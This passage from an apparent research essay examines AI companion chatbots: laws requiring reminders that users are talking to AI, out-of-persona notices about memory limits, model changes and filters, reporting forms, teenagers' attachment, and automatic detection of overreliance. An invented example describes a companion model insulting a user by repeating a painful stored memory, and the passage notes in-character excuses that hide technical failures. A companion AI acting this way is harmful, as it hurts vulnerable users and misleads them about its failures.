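Some of these rules will soon change. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, Connecticut and Washington will require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Eichen and Leong report that Adam's Law repeals California's three-hour reminder for minors and replaces it with broader duties, most of which start in July 2027. One duty is to turn off lasting conversational memory by default for children. That may limit dependence, but children will also have to make sense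 of more occasions when the chatbot forgets what they told it.

No study appears to have tested repeated reminders on people who are attached to an AI companion. There is some evidence that labels affect how close people feel to a partner they have just met. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised experiments in which 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner. The partner's replies had been written in advance by either a person or a language model. In the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only if the researchers had labelled it as human. Attached users, by contrast, usually knew their companion was AI before they grew close to it.

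PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small study in which introducing a chatbot as human led people to reveal more, even when they knew it was a chatbot. If that holds for companion chatbots, a reminder every three hours would have to counteract the effect of a persona that sounds human in every message.

Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of role-taking on the Replika forum, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot for that very reason, because it won't judge them or gossip about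 them at school. Confiding makes people feel closer, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human might even strengthen the bond.

They worry more about isolated users. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when a message reminds them that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, they warn, a user might want to die to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their last message.

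People become attached despite knowing the truth, so knowledge isn't enough to prevent attachment, but attachments might be even stronger without any disclosure. The warning about suicide is based on one message, and there is no evidence that a reminder prompted it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject all reminders. They think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to study how reminders are worded and how they affect dependence.

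A reminder may also fail because it addresses the wrong belief. "This is not a human" contradicts only one of the six explanations for the forgotten funeral, that a hidden person is typing. A user can accept that her companion is software and still think it is grieving, protecting itself or scatterbrained. Cynthia, the Replika user mentioned earlier, took a similar notice as a sign that Replikas did have feelings.

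Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, describe a man who told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him. It responded by asking his name. He said he felt that it wasn't listening and demanded that it "pretend" to be human for once. He already knew it wasn't human, so reminding him at that moment would have repeated his complaint without explaining why Replika had ignored his news.

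### Notices about memory, models and filters

He could have learned more from a notice that appeared at the moment of failure and gave a mechanical cause. The software would have to supply it, since the model can't detect what is missing from its input. The table compares possible notices with the excuses a companion might offer in character. All quotations are invented.

| What happened | In-character excuse | Notice outside the persona | What the notice lets the user do |
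|---|---|---|---|
| Older messages no longer fit in the context window | "I couldn't bear to think about it" | "Theo's replies no longer draw on messages from before 3 May" | Restate the fact, or save it as a memory |
| The company switched models | "I've needed some distance" | "A new model has written Theo's replies since 10 November" | Go back to the old model, if the company allows it |
| A filter replaced the draft reply | "Let's talk about something else" | "A safety filter replaced this reply" | Rephrase, or object to the filter |

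These notices record events but don't always establish their causes. If the funeral messages were missing from the input, the model couldn't have used them. But if a companion turns cold on the day of a model change, it may be because someone edited its persona. A notice that gave a cause nobody had checked would be no more reliable than the excuse.

A visible memory limit would be the easiest to build, since the software already decides which messages to send to the model. It could draw a line in the chat above the oldest message the model still receives. This might keep users from ever attributing forgotten messages to the companion's state of mind. It could also be painful, because a user would see the line move past her first conversations with her companion.

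Users need a dated record of model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a checklist for judging how well companies disclose changes. Its criteria include whether the company discloses which model version runs its chatbot, and whether its list of changes covers the chatbot's behaviour or only the API, the interface that other developers use. A user could read a detailed API record and still not learn why her companion sounds different.

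The record should also show what kind of change occurred. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) distinguishes between removing a character or model, switching the underlying model (as when Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2), and restricting what users and companions may do together. After a model switch, users can try to restore a companion's old manner with instructions, but instructions won't lift a ban on intimate role-play.

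Advance notice could help people prepare. Lai quotes a GPT-4o user who called losing the model "without prior notice" a huge blow to business. China now requires companies to warn users, where possible, before closing a companion service, but this requirement does not cover model changes.

Users who know about a change may still explain the AI's behavior by its thoughts and feelings. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* generally saw model changes as outside forces acting on their companions. A user with that view could read the notice "A safety filter replaced this reply" as confirmation that the company was silencing her partner, though she would have less reason to think that he had rejected her.

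No published study appears to have compared any of these three notices with an in-character excuse. The apology experiment described earlier did not include an excuse based on the chatbot's feelings. ChatGPT has labelled some replies that came from a different model, but nobody appears to have measured whether the labels changed how users explained those replies. A company could test a change notice at its next planned update by showing it to a random half of its users and asking all of them why their companion had changed.

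Many users might prefer the excuse to an error message because it keeps the conversation going in a familiar voice. An error message interrupts the conversation, perhaps when the user is most upset. A small mark beside the reply, which the user could open later, would interrupt less, but fewer people would read the message.

### From "he turned cruel on Tuesday" to a test

A complaint form that makes users choose between "technical problem" and "harmful content" may put off someone who wants to report that her AI companion turned cruel. She doesn't know which category applies, and it is the company's job to find out. No study appears to have tested a form that lets users describe the problem in their own terms, so the following example is invented.

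A woman writes "He turned cruel on Tuesday" in a reporting form. The form accepts this wording and prompts her to select the message that hurt her. She picks one from 9.40 that evening: "You only talk to me because nobody else wants to." The form then shows her everything it would send to the company: that message, the ten before it, the persona instructions and the stored memories the software had added to the input. She removes two messages about her sister's health and agrees to send the rest for this investigation only.

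The software attaches facts that she couldn't have supplied, including the model version, the settings that control randomness and any filter that acted on the reply. It also attaches the change log, which shows that a new model replaced the old one at 2 p.m. on Tuesday.

An engineer can now test whether the new model insults this user more often than the old one when both receive the same input. Because replies vary by chance, the engineer generates 100 with each model. One of the stored memories, "User feels that nobody wants to talk to her", is close to the insult, so the engineer repeats the test without that memory.

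| | Insulting replies with the memory | Insulting replies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| New model | 14 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The memory raised the number of insults from 2 to 14 with the new model but made no difference with the old one. The new model seems to repeat painful memories back to the user, so the engineer can change how the software supplies them and run the test again. If the old model had produced as many insults, the engineer would have looked for another cause, such as an edit to the persona.

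The user may have thought her companion was angry with her. That explanation was wrong, but she named the right day, which led the engineer to the model change. The company could also look for other complaints made about the same model since Tuesday, regardless of whether people had written "cruel", "cold" or "not himself".

The test works only if the company has kept the old model. It also leaves out the messages about her sister, which were part of the original input and might have affected the reply. Asking her to include them would make the test more accurate but would compromise her sister's privacy.

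To include a full transcript in a report, a user would have to share intimate messages with a company she may not trust. Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed were blamed or ignored when they complained, and the transcript would give staff more they could use to blame the user.

Chinese rules require some parts of such a system. According to Latham & Watkins, companies must offer convenient ways to complain, set timelines for responding and let users copy their chat history. A copy of the chat would preserve the cruel message but not the version of the model that wrote it.

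### Teenagers who know it is AI

Even a good reporting form doesn't help people who don't think of complaining. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* examined what people wrote on Reddit about teenagers' relationships with chatbots. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used keywords and GPT-4o-mini to find those that teenagers had probably written. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, after checking that every quotation matched the original word for word.

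Users said they found comfort, explored their identity and practised for relationships, but they also described dependence and trouble with schoolwork and social life. Knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. This supports the doubts about reminders, although the study didn't test any.

The results don't measure how common these experiences are, because the search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and teenagers who never saw a problem would have had little reason to write such posts. The researchers also didn't verify anyone's age, and used a model to identify teenagers' posts. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of those the model classified as teenage were correct, but it missed 26 percent of the teenage posts. The researchers recommend giving users control over a companion's memory,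 letting them take their data elsewhere, and offering technical and emotional help with leaving.

### Detecting risk automatically

Software could look for signs of trouble in users' conversations with the AI. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after excluding those that consisted only of fictional role-play. Human readers looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings were justified. They found at least one of these behaviours in 63 percent of the histories, but harm connected with the AI in only 10.5 percent. Five histories contained 61 percent of the user messages that showed these behaviours.

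The researchers then tested whether three language models could find the same behaviours. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best result for seven of the behaviours.

| User's behaviour | Histories containing it | Best F1 |
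|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion with experiences of its own | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge emotional matters | 13 | 0.93 |
| Feels no need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Is distressed that it seems not to care | 2 | 0.96 |
| Returns to it compulsively | 1 | 0 |

The models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. Of those 12, the behaviour closest to attributing a mind to the chatbot only just met it. The models missed every case of the other two behaviours, which are among the most worrying. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many combinations of models and instructions and reported the best for each behaviour.

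Real conversations would produce many more false alarms. One in five messages in the test sets showed the behaviour in question, whereas only 201 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection showed trust in the AI's advice. Suppose, as an illustration, that a detector has a precision and recall of 0.9 on the test set. Out of 100 messages, it finds 18 of the 20 real cases and wrongly flags 2 of the other 80, or 2.5 percent. In the full collection, it would find about 181 real cases and wrongly flag about 313 messages. Its precision would be

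181 / (181 + 313) ≈ 0.37.

Nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The true share could be lower, because the researchers deliberately included other signs of overreliance in half of the comparison messages, and these are harder to tell apart than small talk.

Software has to read users' conversations to do this, which reduces their privacy. To assess one message, the models used up to five messages before it and five after it. A system that intervened immediately wouldn't have the later messages, so it might be less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models on their own computers to avoid sending the chats to another company, and all the participants had consented. Of the 303 people in the original survey, only 167 had agreed to donate their conversations. An app that scanned everyone's chats would include people who would have refused.

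Detecting a user's distress also doesn't explain the failure behind it. One participant told her AI companion, in the researchers' paraphrase, that it no longer sent her gifts, flowers and poems and seemed less "invested in our relationship". A detector could flag her distress, but only the company's records could show whether a model change had ended the gifts.

### When help feels like punishment

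A company's response to a flag can also hurt the user. The ChatGPT user who told Eom and colleagues that the safety system felt like a punishment objected partly to the change of voice. A user who confides in a companion and gets a formal warning may conclude that the companion has rejected her, and so see the safety measure as another failure she has to explain.

Advice can hurt even when the chatbot gives it kindly. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one participant's chatbot told her she should see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The advice was sensible, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get.

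Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns rather than single messages, and in proportion to the risk. Fewer people should then be warned by mistake, but the company would have to wait for a pattern to develop, which is hard to justify when someone mentions suicide. For less urgent signs, a company could first ask the user whether anything about her companion has changed. If she says he stopped sending poems last week, the company has a date to check.
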